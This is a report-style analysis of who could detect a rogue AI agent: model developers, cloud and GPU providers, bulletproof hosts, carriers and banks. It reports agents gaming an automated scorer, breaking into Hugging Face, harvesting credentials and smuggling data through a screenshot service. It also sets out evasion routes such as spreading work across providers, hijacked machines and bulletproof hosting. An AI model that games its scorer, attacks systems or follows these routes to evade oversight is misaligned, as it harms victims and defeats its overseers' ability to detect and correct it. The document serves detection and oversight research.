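A case from February 2025 shows how a developer might still notice an agent that runs on an open-weight model. OpenAI found a Chinese surveillance tool called "Peer Review", which monitored social media for anti-state speech. Its operators had probably built the tool on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, but one of them used OpenAI's service to debug the code, according to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models*. Meta would have had no logs of the tool. An agent that debugged its own code with an open-weight model would not be exposed in this way.

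A stolen copy of a private model would be just as invisible once it was running elsewhere, so the developer's best chance would be to notice the theft. Stolen accounts are a milder problem because their activity would still produce logs, though under a real customer's name. The same database lists a 2024 case in which attackers allegedly used stolen credentials to access AI models on cloud services.

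An agent could also divide its work among several providers. It might plan with one company's model, write code with another's and use an open-weight model for anything the first two would refuse. One developer might then see a request for a program that copies files, while another sees a question about how to rent a server. Again, someone would have to combine the records, and either company might have no text to share because of a zero-data-retention contract.

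### How far outsiders can check

An outsider who wants to verify a developer's account usually needs the developer's permission, so the terms of access matter. The most detailed example is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), in which two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they found limitations in the data. They took no payment.

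OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The parties agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, so they had to ask for data.

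They still established a lot from the records they received, which included about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already knew how to generate the answers to their tasks, and mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. Most early accounts had given a different main motive.

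To test whether OpenAI had given them enough material, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check against missing transcripts, although it would not reveal agents that had communicated somewhere else. There was so much data that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

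Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's own report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents. The outside investigators could describe the prompt, in which the researchers told each agent to use one specific vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

However, the investigators did not examine why OpenAI let the test continue after the June alert, or whether its account of who knew what is complete. Both topics are important for establishing who noticed and who spoke up. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

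Critics of the terms objected that OpenAI got credit for an independent investigation while controlling its scope and text, and that METR and Redwood's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. One critic wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. OpenAI does not seem to have answered these criticisms directly. In July, before the terms were public, it had promised a thorough review with external advisers and oversight from its safety committee, and then a public technical report, according to Fortune (2026). This would meet a demand for more information, but not for investigators whom OpenAI does not choose.

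The criticism of the terms is fair, but the redactions seem to have done less damage than the limits on scope. Wijk and colleagues reported that, except where they said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic's arrangements with METR show how much redaction can vary, even at one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came two weeks later, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

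| Outside review | What the reviewers could use | What the company could remove | What it did remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues, at OpenAI | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, interviews | Anything not public | Some details, mostly described in the text |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, on Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Anything, including the whole review | Nothing |
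| METR, on AI research at Anthropic | High access to the company | Anything not public | Most of the most informative evidence |

Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's ability to notice a rogue agent.

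The reviewers depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down. After an earlier review of the company in 2025, METR acknowledged that it had taken many claims on trust and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the process.

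## What cloud and GPU rental providers can see

When an agent runs an open-weight model, the model's developer has no logs of it. But if the agent rents the computer it runs on, the computer's owner has a customer account, a payment history and measurements of the machine. The owner might be a large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or a smaller firm that rents out GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. An agent that pays for access to a developer's model may need only a cheap, ordinary server for its own software, where it would look like the many small websites and business programs that run on such servers.

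*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail what cloud providers record, drawing on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. It focuses on companies that train the most advanced models, but an agent's rental would produce the same kinds of record.

### The records of a rental

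At sign-up, providers collect names, billing addresses, phone numbers and sometimes identity documents. They also log the network address, device type and language setting of each visit. Inconsistencies in these records might reveal an agent, for example if an account's owner claims to live in Leeds but connects only from another company's data centre. But many lawful businesses automate their accounts in a way that looks the same, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the information.

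An agent could also use someone else's account, in which case the account records would identify the wrong person. OpenAI found that one of its agents had collected 14 Hugging Face users' credentials from a public dataset and posted them for other agents to use, and at Modal the agents took over a customer's application. Criminals already sell this kind of access. *The LLMJacked cloud bill is affecting SA organisations* (Juma, 2026) describes research by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant on "LLM mixers", underground services that pool stolen cloud credentials and resell access to language models. The account's real owner gets the bill and may be the first to notice the misuse.

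Payment records show who paid, but not what the rented machines are used for. If the card was stolen, the provider may learn of it only when the cardholder disputes the charge, and by then the agent may have moved elsewhere.

The type of machine and the hours of use are much harder to fake, because the provider assigns the machine and meters it. Multiplying the machine's top speed by the hours gives an upper limit on how much computing the customer did, which is a good way to rule out large training runs. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order of 2023, would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. But an agent that only runs a finished model might need just a handful of chips. From the machine type and hours alone, the provider couldn't distinguish it from a legitimate service, such as one that answers a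 dental practice's messages, because either could keep a single GPU server working steadily for months.

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a machine. These records can show where traffic went, when, and how much there was, which might reveal an agent downloading a large model or copying the same number of gigabytes to one new machine after another. Alibaba's firewall flagged the ROME agent because of its traffic. But the destination can mislead. During the Hugging Face break-in, anyone looking at the traffic of one of OpenAI's agents would have seen it using a public screenshot service. The agent had packed a small web page into a very long web address, which it had the service open. The page fetched the data the agent wanted, and the agent read the data from the screenshot.

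Providers track processor load and power use to keep their machines running properly. Researchers have studied these measurements the most, mainly because the data can show what kind of computing a customer is doing.

An organisation under attack can look up which provider owns the attacking network address and send it a complaint, and the provider can match the address and time to a customer. A complaint connects an account to actual harm, which the provider's own measurements rarely do. But it requires a victim who notices, so an agent that earned its money by ordinary freelance work might never cause one. When a complaint arrives, the provider may forward it to the customer for an explanation, and an agent can write a plausible reply. Closing the account instead settles the complaint without anyone finding out what was running. The provider may then wipe the machine for the next customer,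 which destroys the best evidence.

### Inside the machine

That evidence is the agent's instructions, the text it exchanges with its model and the commands it runs, all stored in the machine's memory or on its disks. On an ordinary cloud machine, the provider could usually read them because it controls the software that divides one physical computer among several customers. Contracts and internal rules stop it from looking, and few hospitals or banks would rent computers without that protection. According to Heim and colleagues, providers open customers' data without permission only when they must do so to keep the system healthy or when the law compels them.

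Confidential computing also removes the provider's technical ability to read a customer's memory. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that it never gives to the host, so staff who copied it, even under a court order, would get only scrambled data. The processor also signs a statement of which software it has loaded, which lets the customer check that nobody has tampered with the machine before sending it anything secret. Nvidia's H100 and many recent data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have this feature. The provider can still see the account, payments, hours, network traffic and power use, and can still switch the machine off.

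Heim and colleagues hope to use the same hardware for oversight. A customer could prove one fact about its work, such as having run a particular safety test, while keeping everything else private. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. They would probably do little to expose a rogue agent, because the easiest facts to prove would not distinguish it from a lawful customer. For example, a provider could demand proof that a machine runs a well-known model, but a rogue agent may well be running one. Proof that a monitoring program is reading the model's conversations would be far more useful, but lawful customers would have good reason to refuse it.

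### Telling one kind of computing from another

Workload classification means working out from outside measurements whether a machine is training a model, running one or doing something else, such as rendering video. It is possible because training involves more steps than running a model. To run a model, a GPU makes a forward pass, which computes the model's output. Training adds a backward pass after each forward pass, to work out how to change the model's parameters, and then an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text.

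*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the best measured accuracy for separating training from all other work, 98.2%. Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 programs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, for 1,404 runs in total, and once a second read nine counters built into the chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. Heim and colleagues cite older research in which classifiers reached 95% accuracy on a different task, identifying which of ten kinds of model design an AI program used. Heim and colleagues doubted that such results would hold up in a real data centre, partly because researchers had mostly run the test programs themselves. The same doubt applies to the 98.2% figure, although the wide range of chips makes the newer result more convincing.

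Disguising the training makes the classifier less accurate. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised ways to hide training and then retrained the classifier to catch them. In the last round, they assumed the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, and some of the new methods escaped the previous version up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of these methods, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the others. The hardest to catch trained only a small add-on to the model and placed the brief updates between long stretches of ordinary use.

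These counters are trustworthy only if the customer cannot tamper with them, and a customer who rents a whole machine may control the software that reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models the classifier had not seen before. Installing such probes requires physical access to every machine, which a cloud company has and an outside regulator usually doesn't. A meter on the whole building would be cheaper but much less informative. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models such a meter's reading as the sum of one dominant job and a background of smaller ones. That might be enough to find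 a huge training run, but an agent on one server would be indistinguishable from the background.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not find a rogue agent, because it would put the agent in the same class as millions of lawful users. If a rogue agent and a customer-service company run the same open-weight model, their GPUs perform the same kind of forward passes, and the important difference is in the text the model processes. Rahman and Tajdari chose counters that carry no information about that text, to protect customers' privacy. Their examples of lawful use include running open-weight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, which a self-sustaining agent might also choose.

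The timing of a customer's GPU use might provide a little evidence that a rogue agent is running. The GPU may run in bursts, with pauses while the agent waits for a tool, and continue through the night, but lawful agents produce the same pattern. A rogue agent that retrained itself would be easier to distinguish from customers who only run models, but many customers who train models are lawful too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and running a model may come to look more alike as their designs converge, which would make this distinction less useful. It adds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing the computing used to run models.

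### How many alerts would be right

Suppose a provider nevertheless built a detector for rogue agents. As an illustration, suppose also that ten of its one million accounts belong to rogue agents, and that the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag nine rogue accounts and about 1,000 others, so only about one alert in 112 would be correct.

If each alert took half an hour, checking them all would take about 500 hours, or roughly three months of one person's working time. A large cloud company could easily do that once, but doing it every week would be harder to justify, especially when staff could not look inside the machine to resolve an alert.

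An error rate of 0.1% may also be optimistic. Rahman and Tajdari measured 3.06% on what is probably an easier task. The table shows the results for that rate and for two ways of improving the odds. The second check in the last row confirms 90% of the correct alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| Illustrative case | Rogue accounts flagged | Lawful accounts flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
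| All accounts, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| All accounts, 3.06% wrongly flagged | 9 | About 30,600 | 0.03% |
| Only 20,000 accounts with powerful GPUs, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 9 | About 20 | 31% |
| All accounts, 0.1% wrongly flagged, then a second check | About 8 | About 10 | 45% |

Narrowing the search helps a great deal, and billing records would make it easy. But the third row assumes that all ten rogue agents rent powerful GPUs. An agent that paid for access to a developer's model would not need to rent them, so the filter would exclude it before the detector ran. The last row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both might well flag a lawful business that runs automated accounts at all hours.

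Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator would want a sensitive detector, while a provider would probably set a higher threshold to avoid flagging paying customers. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but miss more rogue agents.

### Large clouds and small marketplaces

Heim and colleagues found that large and small providers collect many of the same records. They probably differ more in how carefully they check identities and how many people they pay to review the records. A large cloud company has fraud and abuse teams, and it may limit how many powerful GPUs a new customer can rent. At a small firm, the engineer who keeps the machines running may also answer complaints. Some small firms ask for little more than an email address and a means of payment, though there is little public evidence on how common this is.

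GPU marketplaces are websites that match customers with people or companies with spare processors. The website has the customer's account and payment details, while the machine's owner can see how heavily the machine is used and where its traffic goes, but may not know who rented it. Evidence is similarly split when a cloud company sells through a reseller, because only the reseller deals with whoever uses the machine.

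A hobbyist who rents out a home computer has no compliance department forbidding them to look at the files on it, and looking may be quite easy unless the machine uses confidential computing. Hobbyists might therefore be more likely than anyone at a large cloud company to read an agent's instructions, but less likely to know whom to tell.

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires smaller GPU clouds to disclose who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia will be able to compare customers across many competing firms. But the lists would mostly show large customers who book in advance, and an agent that rented a GPU by the hour six months later would not be on them.

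### The attempt to require identity checks

US law does not seem to require cloud companies in general to verify who their customers are. The main attempt to change this is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed on 29 January 2024 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls. It would have required American cloud infrastructure companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on their foreign customers and to report those who trained very large models. The checks would also have applied to foreign resellers, and the department could have restricted foreign hackers' access. The bureau justified the proposal by comparison with other industries that already check their customers to prevent fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism.

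The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal drew on a 2021 executive order on foreign hacking and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy of the proposal from March 2025. The proposal does not appear to have taken effect since.

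Heim and colleagues argue for know-your-customer (KYC) checks because identity records would connect computing to real people and companies, which would help investigators after an incident. They add that governments already give banks and airlines similar duties. They would extend the checks to American customers. But they would concentrate on customers who rent enough computing to train the most advanced models, a group small enough for a provider to investigate who really owns each one.

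This is a sensible way to keep costs down, but it greatly weakens the case with respect to rogue agents. A self-sustaining agent would probably be a small customer at first, and the paper explicitly leaves aside whether providers should check all their foreign customers. The 2024 proposal would have covered small accounts, but it was aimed at foreigners, and an agent has no nationality and could claim to be a US company.

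Heim and colleagues cite the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, as objecting that checking every foreign customer would do little against hackers, harm privacy and make American providers less competitive. The first objection is also serious for agents, because the real owner of a stolen account has already passed the identity check, and by 2024 websites were advertising AI-generated photographs of fake identity documents. Checks would still make it harder to open a hundred accounts, and a forged document may be a useful clue later.

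The cost objection is most persuasive for small providers, which would have to pay for verification without a large company's legal staff. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition represents such businesses, among others. Its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked, among other things, that providers be able to rely on customers' own certifications about the AI models they train. That is reasonable for a company that can't see inside its customers' machines, but a rogue agent would presumably lie on the certification if it needed to.

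Heim and colleagues share some of the critics' concerns about privacy and trade. European courts have twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States, so American providers might face conflicting laws if they had to report on European customers. Customers who disliked the checks could also move to providers in other countries. An agent could move more easily than most customers, since it has no staff or offices and can copy itself to a new server in the time a download takes.

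Since 2024, the US government has pursued KYC mainly through its restrictions on chip exports. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made certain exports to China conditional on customer checks and lists of remote users. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which followed on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers.

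According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 counts for roughly 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. A rogue agent that rented eight through a Delaware shell company would be far below the threshold, and the shell company would have no Chinese parent.

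## Hosting that hides agents from cooperative observers

Identity checks and abuse complaints work only if the hosting company is willing to act on them. A bulletproof host rents servers to criminals and knowingly ignores complaints and official requests. One such firm, Virtualine, boasted on a hacking forum in June 2025 about how much abuse it had ignored, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). If a self-sustaining agent rented a server from such a host, the company could see much of what an ordinary provider sees but would not volunteer that information.

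### How bulletproof hosting works

A host needs machines, internet addresses and a connection to the rest of the internet, and it often gets all three from lawful companies. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with other agencies from the US and five allied countries, warns that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell infrastructure they have leased or stolen from ordinary hosting firms, data centres and clouds. These suppliers may not know that their infrastructure is being resold. Many bulletproof hosts own no servers and act as marketplaces, according to the security company Trend Micro.

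Each reseller adds another company between a machine's owner and its user. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of abusive networks, compared two hosts with machines in the Netherlands. One owned its hardware and sold through public websites that anyone could trace to its companies. The other operated through a shell company, kept some of its servers in another firm's data centre and probably advertised through brands with no visible link to it. A complaint about the second host might reach a data centre that knew only the shell company.

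Regional registries publish who holds each block of internet addresses, and each network that announces blocks to the rest of the internet has its own number. CISA warns that a hosting provider can get a new network number in two to five business days and move its addresses there, so lists of bad networks quickly go out of date. Providers also spread their servers across several networks, and blocking any of those networks entirely would cut off lawful customers.

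A host's operators often live in a country that does not answer foreign requests. Media Land, one of the largest bulletproof hosts, operated from St Petersburg, and Russia has no extradition treaty with the United States, according to The Record's *US unseals indictment against alleged operators of Russian bulletproof hosting service*. But the servers may be in other countries. The U.S. Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* alleges that Media Land also ran infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. Police in the last three could seize a server even if they could never arrest its owner.

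Russian authorities do sometimes act against these firms for their own reasons. In April 2025 they raided the headquarters of Aeza, another St Petersburg host, and arrested two founders over a drug marketplace. A year later, a Moscow court put Media Land's owner under house arrest in a payment fraud case, and his service collapsed, according to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026). Neither case looks like a response to a foreign request. Russian authorities would presumably be less interested in an agent that harmed only foreigners.

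An investigator who sends a bulletproof host a request about an agent might also lose track of the agent as a result. In March 2026, Virtualine advertised an "additional protection plan", under which it would respond to an official request about a customer by moving the customer's server to another shell company and switching it back on.

### What happened to the networks after sanctions

Governments sanctioned several of these hosts in 2025. The results depended heavily on whether anyone seized the machines at the same time.

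The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers in February, and the UK government also sanctioned a related company and six employees. The next day, Dutch police took 127 of its servers from a data centre in Amsterdam, according to The Record's *Dutch police say they took down 127 servers*. The police had been investigating for a long time, so they could act before Zservers had much chance to move.

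Aeza had more time to move its addresses. On 1 July 2025, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned the group and a British branch that it used to lease addresses to criminals (*Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*). The security company Recorded Future (2025) saw Aeza begin to reassign addresses within 24 hours to a Serbian company that was only hours old. On 20 July, another security company, Silent Push, detected Aeza's addresses moving to a new network run by Hypercore, a British company. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November, 141 days after the first sanctions, in a round that also covered the Serbian company (The Record, *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*).

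Stark Industries, a hosting company that Russian intelligence agencies used, apparently transferred its assets before EU sanctions against it took effect. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that news of the planned sanctions leaked nearly two weeks early, in May 2025, and that the assets passed to a Dutch-controlled business in the meantime. One of the men behind that business denies that the transfer was meant to evade sanctions. Dutch investigators arrested him and a colleague a year later and seized more than 800 servers.

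Media Land's case took longest. American officials had been investigating since 2019, according to CyberScoop's *Russian trio indicted for allegedly running bulletproof hosting providers that spurred cybercrime*. They obtained an indictment in December 2024, announced sanctions in November 2025 and unsealed the indictment in July 2026. Meanwhile, an unknown hacker had leaked Media Land's internal files, which Risky Bulletin describes as covering past customers, the services they bought and what they hosted. A host's records can therefore still leak even if it refuses to cooperate. Some hosts guard against this by keeping fewer records. CrazyRDP, from which Dutch police seized about 250 servers in November 2025, offered accounts without identity checks or logs, according to TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting*.

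In the Aeza case, outsiders could use address registries and routing data to follow the network from one front company to the next almost in real time. However, these records show only who claims to hold an address and how traffic reaches it, so they would not distinguish a server that runs an agent from one that sends spam.

### The carriers that connect these hosts

An upstream carrier, which sells a host its connection to the wider internet, can see which addresses exchange traffic, when and how much, although encryption usually hides the content. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) used such data from a large carrier and an internet exchange to study a German host that operated from a former NATO bunker, which police raided in 2019.

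Carriers can also cut a host off, but they seldom have much reason to. Recorded Future found in late 2025 that about half of Aeza's address blocks still reached the internet through aurologic, a German carrier, and that some other suspect hosts depended on it entirely. Aurologic's chief executive had argued that the sanctioned Aeza Group was not its contractual customer and that aurologic complied with German law. Its caution is understandable, since a carrier that cuts off a customer loses income and may cut off lawful users, but it means that the best-placed remaining observer may wait for a court order.

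Even a cooperative carrier might notice nothing unusual. When newspapers linked its network to attacks on Danish government sites, MIRhosting, the Dutch carrier that connected Stark's successor, said it had found no unusual traffic and received no complaints. Traffic spikes are a reasonable way to find a large attack, but a quiet agent would not cause them.

### Hijacked machines

Rental firms and banks would not see an agent on hijacked computers, but it can still appear in network records. The address registry identifies the computer owner's internet provider, which can see the traffic but would normally assume that it comes from its customer.

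The owners of hijacked devices are poor observers. In June 2026 the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, NCSC (2026), announced that it and the police had taken down a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under remote control) of at least 17 million computers, tablets and phones. The NCSC learned of it from a security researcher. The botnet's 200 control servers, all in the Netherlands, each managed about 85,000 devices on average, and investigators could disable the network by dealing with those servers.

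An agent that spread itself might not need a central server for instructions. In the Anthropic experiment with a self-copying program, each target machine received its own working model. The copies might still communicate, and they would have to attack new machines to spread, so the organisations they attacked might still notice them.

A capable model is also more conspicuous to the owner than ordinary malware. A gaming graphics card drawing 300 watts around the clock uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours a day, about a quarter of what an average American household uses. The fan would be loud and the owner's games would run badly. Most people who noticed would probably suspect a virus or a cryptocurrency miner and reinstall the operating system, which would solve their problem but also destroy the evidence.

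Trend Micro notes that criminals tend to use hijacked machines for short-lived work such as sending spam, because the owner could discover the intrusion and remove them at any time. Losing one machine would set back a self-copying agent less, provided it had copied its memory and credentials elsewhere.

### Peer-to-peer computing markets

Peer-to-peer computing markets, such as Akash and Golem, use software to match buyers with people who have spare machines, and buyers usually pay in cryptocurrency. Unlike an ordinary GPU marketplace, a fully peer-to-peer market has no company running it, so nobody reviews sign-ups or receives abuse complaints for the whole market.

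The machine's owner becomes the main observer but may know nothing about the buyer except a cryptocurrency address. Few of these markets are entirely peer-to-peer. A company often develops the software or runs a popular website for finding machines, and some sellers are ordinary data centres. Any of them might cooperate with an investigation, but each would have only part of the record.

These markets may suit an AI agent better than a bulletproof host because some of them rent out GPUs. But the largest open-weight models need several powerful GPUs connected by very fast links, and home internet connections are far too slow for this. To run such a model, an agent would probably have to rent all the GPUs from one owner, who is more likely to be a business with lawyers and a reputation than a hobbyist.

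The table compares what remains in the three cases.

| Observer | Bulletproof hosting | Hijacked machines | Peer-to-peer market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that rents out the machine | Has some records but conceals them | None | None for the whole market; individual owners see their own machines |
| Network carriers | See traffic patterns | See traffic that appears to be the owner's | See traffic that appears to be the owner's |
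| Address registries | Show the host, often a shell company | Show the owner's internet provider | Show the seller or its internet provider |
| Domain name records | Show any web names the agent registers | The same | The same |
| Payment records | Mostly cryptocurrency | None for the computing | Mostly cryptocurrency |
| Victims | Organisations the agent attacks | The same, plus the machines' owners | Organisations the agent attacks |

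Domain name records help observers only if the agent needs a domain name, for example to run a website. An agent that only sent requests to other people's services would not need one.

### How much this helps an AI agent

Bulletproof hosting mainly protects customers from being shut down after complaints, and does less to keep them from being noticed. An agent that did lawful freelance work might attract no complaints and so gain nothing from it. Moving there would also put the agent among customers whom police and security companies watch closely. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that when American prosecutors seized the domain in October 2026, the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs had already found that one Russian drug marketplace supplied nearly 44% of the direct payments it traced to the host that year.

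These hosts probably own few of the GPUs that a capable model needs, although the evidence is thin. Intel 471 lists phishing pages, spam systems and malware control servers among the services that criminals run on them, and ordinary servers without GPUs can handle all of these. The American announcements about Aeza and Media Land do not mention GPUs, but prosecutors would have had little reason to mention them.

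A host that expects raids also has a good financial reason to keep its machines cheap. Servers with eight top-end GPUs cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. If Zservers' 127 machines had cost $300,000 apiece, it would have lost about $38 million of equipment in the Amsterdam raid. Such a host could instead resell GPU access from a lawful cloud company, but that company would then be an observer again, although its customer would be a shell company.

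An agent could avoid the problem by running only its own software on the bulletproof server and calling a model hosted elsewhere. This would use too little bandwidth to give a carrier any reason to notice. If each call sent 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) at about four bytes each, 1,000 calls a day would send about 400 megabytes, less than an hour of high-definition video.

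However, this arrangement hides only the agent's server, which reveals less about the agent than its model use does. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic can log the agent's use of its model even if the server's owner ignores abuse complaints. If another company runs an open-weight model for the agent, that company has a customer account on record and perhaps the text the model processed. The agent avoids both kinds of observer only if its model runs somewhere uncooperative, such as on hijacked machines or on a model server that someone has left open to the internet.

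The server's address could even help a developer find the agent. CISA recommends that organisations compare their traffic with lists of known malicious addresses, some of which are free, and developers could check their customers' connections in the same way. Suppose that 100 of a developer's million accounts belong to rogue agents, and that 30 of those and 1,000 others connect from listed addresses. About 3% of the flagged accounts would belong to rogue agents. Many of the rest may well belong to human criminals, whom the developer also wants to find, so staff would have more reason to keep reading these alerts than most other alerts. The check would miss any agent that routed its requests through an unlisted address.

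The drawback is that people who investigate bulletproof hosts expect to find human criminals. A security company that traced an intrusion to Virtualine would probably add the agent to its list of ransomware gangs, just as the first analysts of the RubyGems flood blamed human attackers. Police could make the same mistake after a raid. Dutch police have seized well over 1,000 servers from Zservers, CrazyRDP and Stark's successor since February 2025. If one of those servers had held an agent's instructions and logs, the investigators would have had better evidence than most cloud companies see, but they would have been searching it for evidence of human crime.

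## What banks and payment processors see, and the reports they file in secret

An agent that rents computers from a lawful company will usually pay by card or bank transfer. Banks, unlike hosting companies, must watch customers' transactions for signs of crime and report suspicions to the government. They must also keep those reports secret. A bank could therefore report an agent's account without the public, or even the hosting company, knowing.

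### Following one payment

Suppose an agent rents eight GPUs for 30 days at $2 an hour each. The bill is 8 GPUs × 720 hours × $2 = $11,520, or $384 a day. If the agent pays by card, the rental firm sends the card details to its payment processor. The processor then sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves or refuses the request within seconds, and the money moves later.

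| Organisation | What it records | What might look odd | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing bank | The holder's identity details, all income and spending on the account, the merchant's name and line of business, the devices used for online banking | A personal account that spends $384 a day on computing and nothing on food or rent | What the customer rented or ran |
| Card network | Card number, amount, time and merchant, for cards from many banks | A run of large charges on a new card | The rest of the account |
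| Payment processor | The card and merchant, and often the buyer's email, device and network address | One device using cards in several names | Where the money came from |
| GPU rental firm | Customer account, machine type, hours, network traffic | A card in a different name from the account | Where the money came from |

A bank transfer would bypass the card network and usually the processor, and leave records at the two banks.

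The issuing bank has the best view of the money because it sees income and spending together. A personal account that receives freelance earnings, all of which go to GPUs, would stand out from ordinary ones. The same pattern would look much more normal in the business account of a two-person software company whose founders use other cards for personal expenses. An agent posing as such a company would probably attract little attention at $11,520 a month.

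If its model fitted on a single GPU, the agent could also rent the eight GPUs through separate accounts at eight banks. Each bank would then see a small business with a hosting bill of $1,440 a month. A shell company could also open several accounts at one bank. In November 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports, proposed making permanent an exemption that lets banks skip rechecking a company's owners each time it opens an account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). The exemption seems to make detection only slightly harder, since the bank would still have all the accounts under one company's name.

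Banks also have to deal with a growing number of lawful agents. Two industry leaders warned at a conference in June that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The same gap would hide a rogue agent that spent its operator's money on extra servers, because the payment would be genuine and the bank never receives the instructions that the agent disobeyed.

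Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are working on a "know your agent" framework that would let payment firms and marketplaces recognise trusted agents (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*). This should help with agents that identify themselves, but it would do little about an agent that logs in as a human customer.

### From suspicion to report

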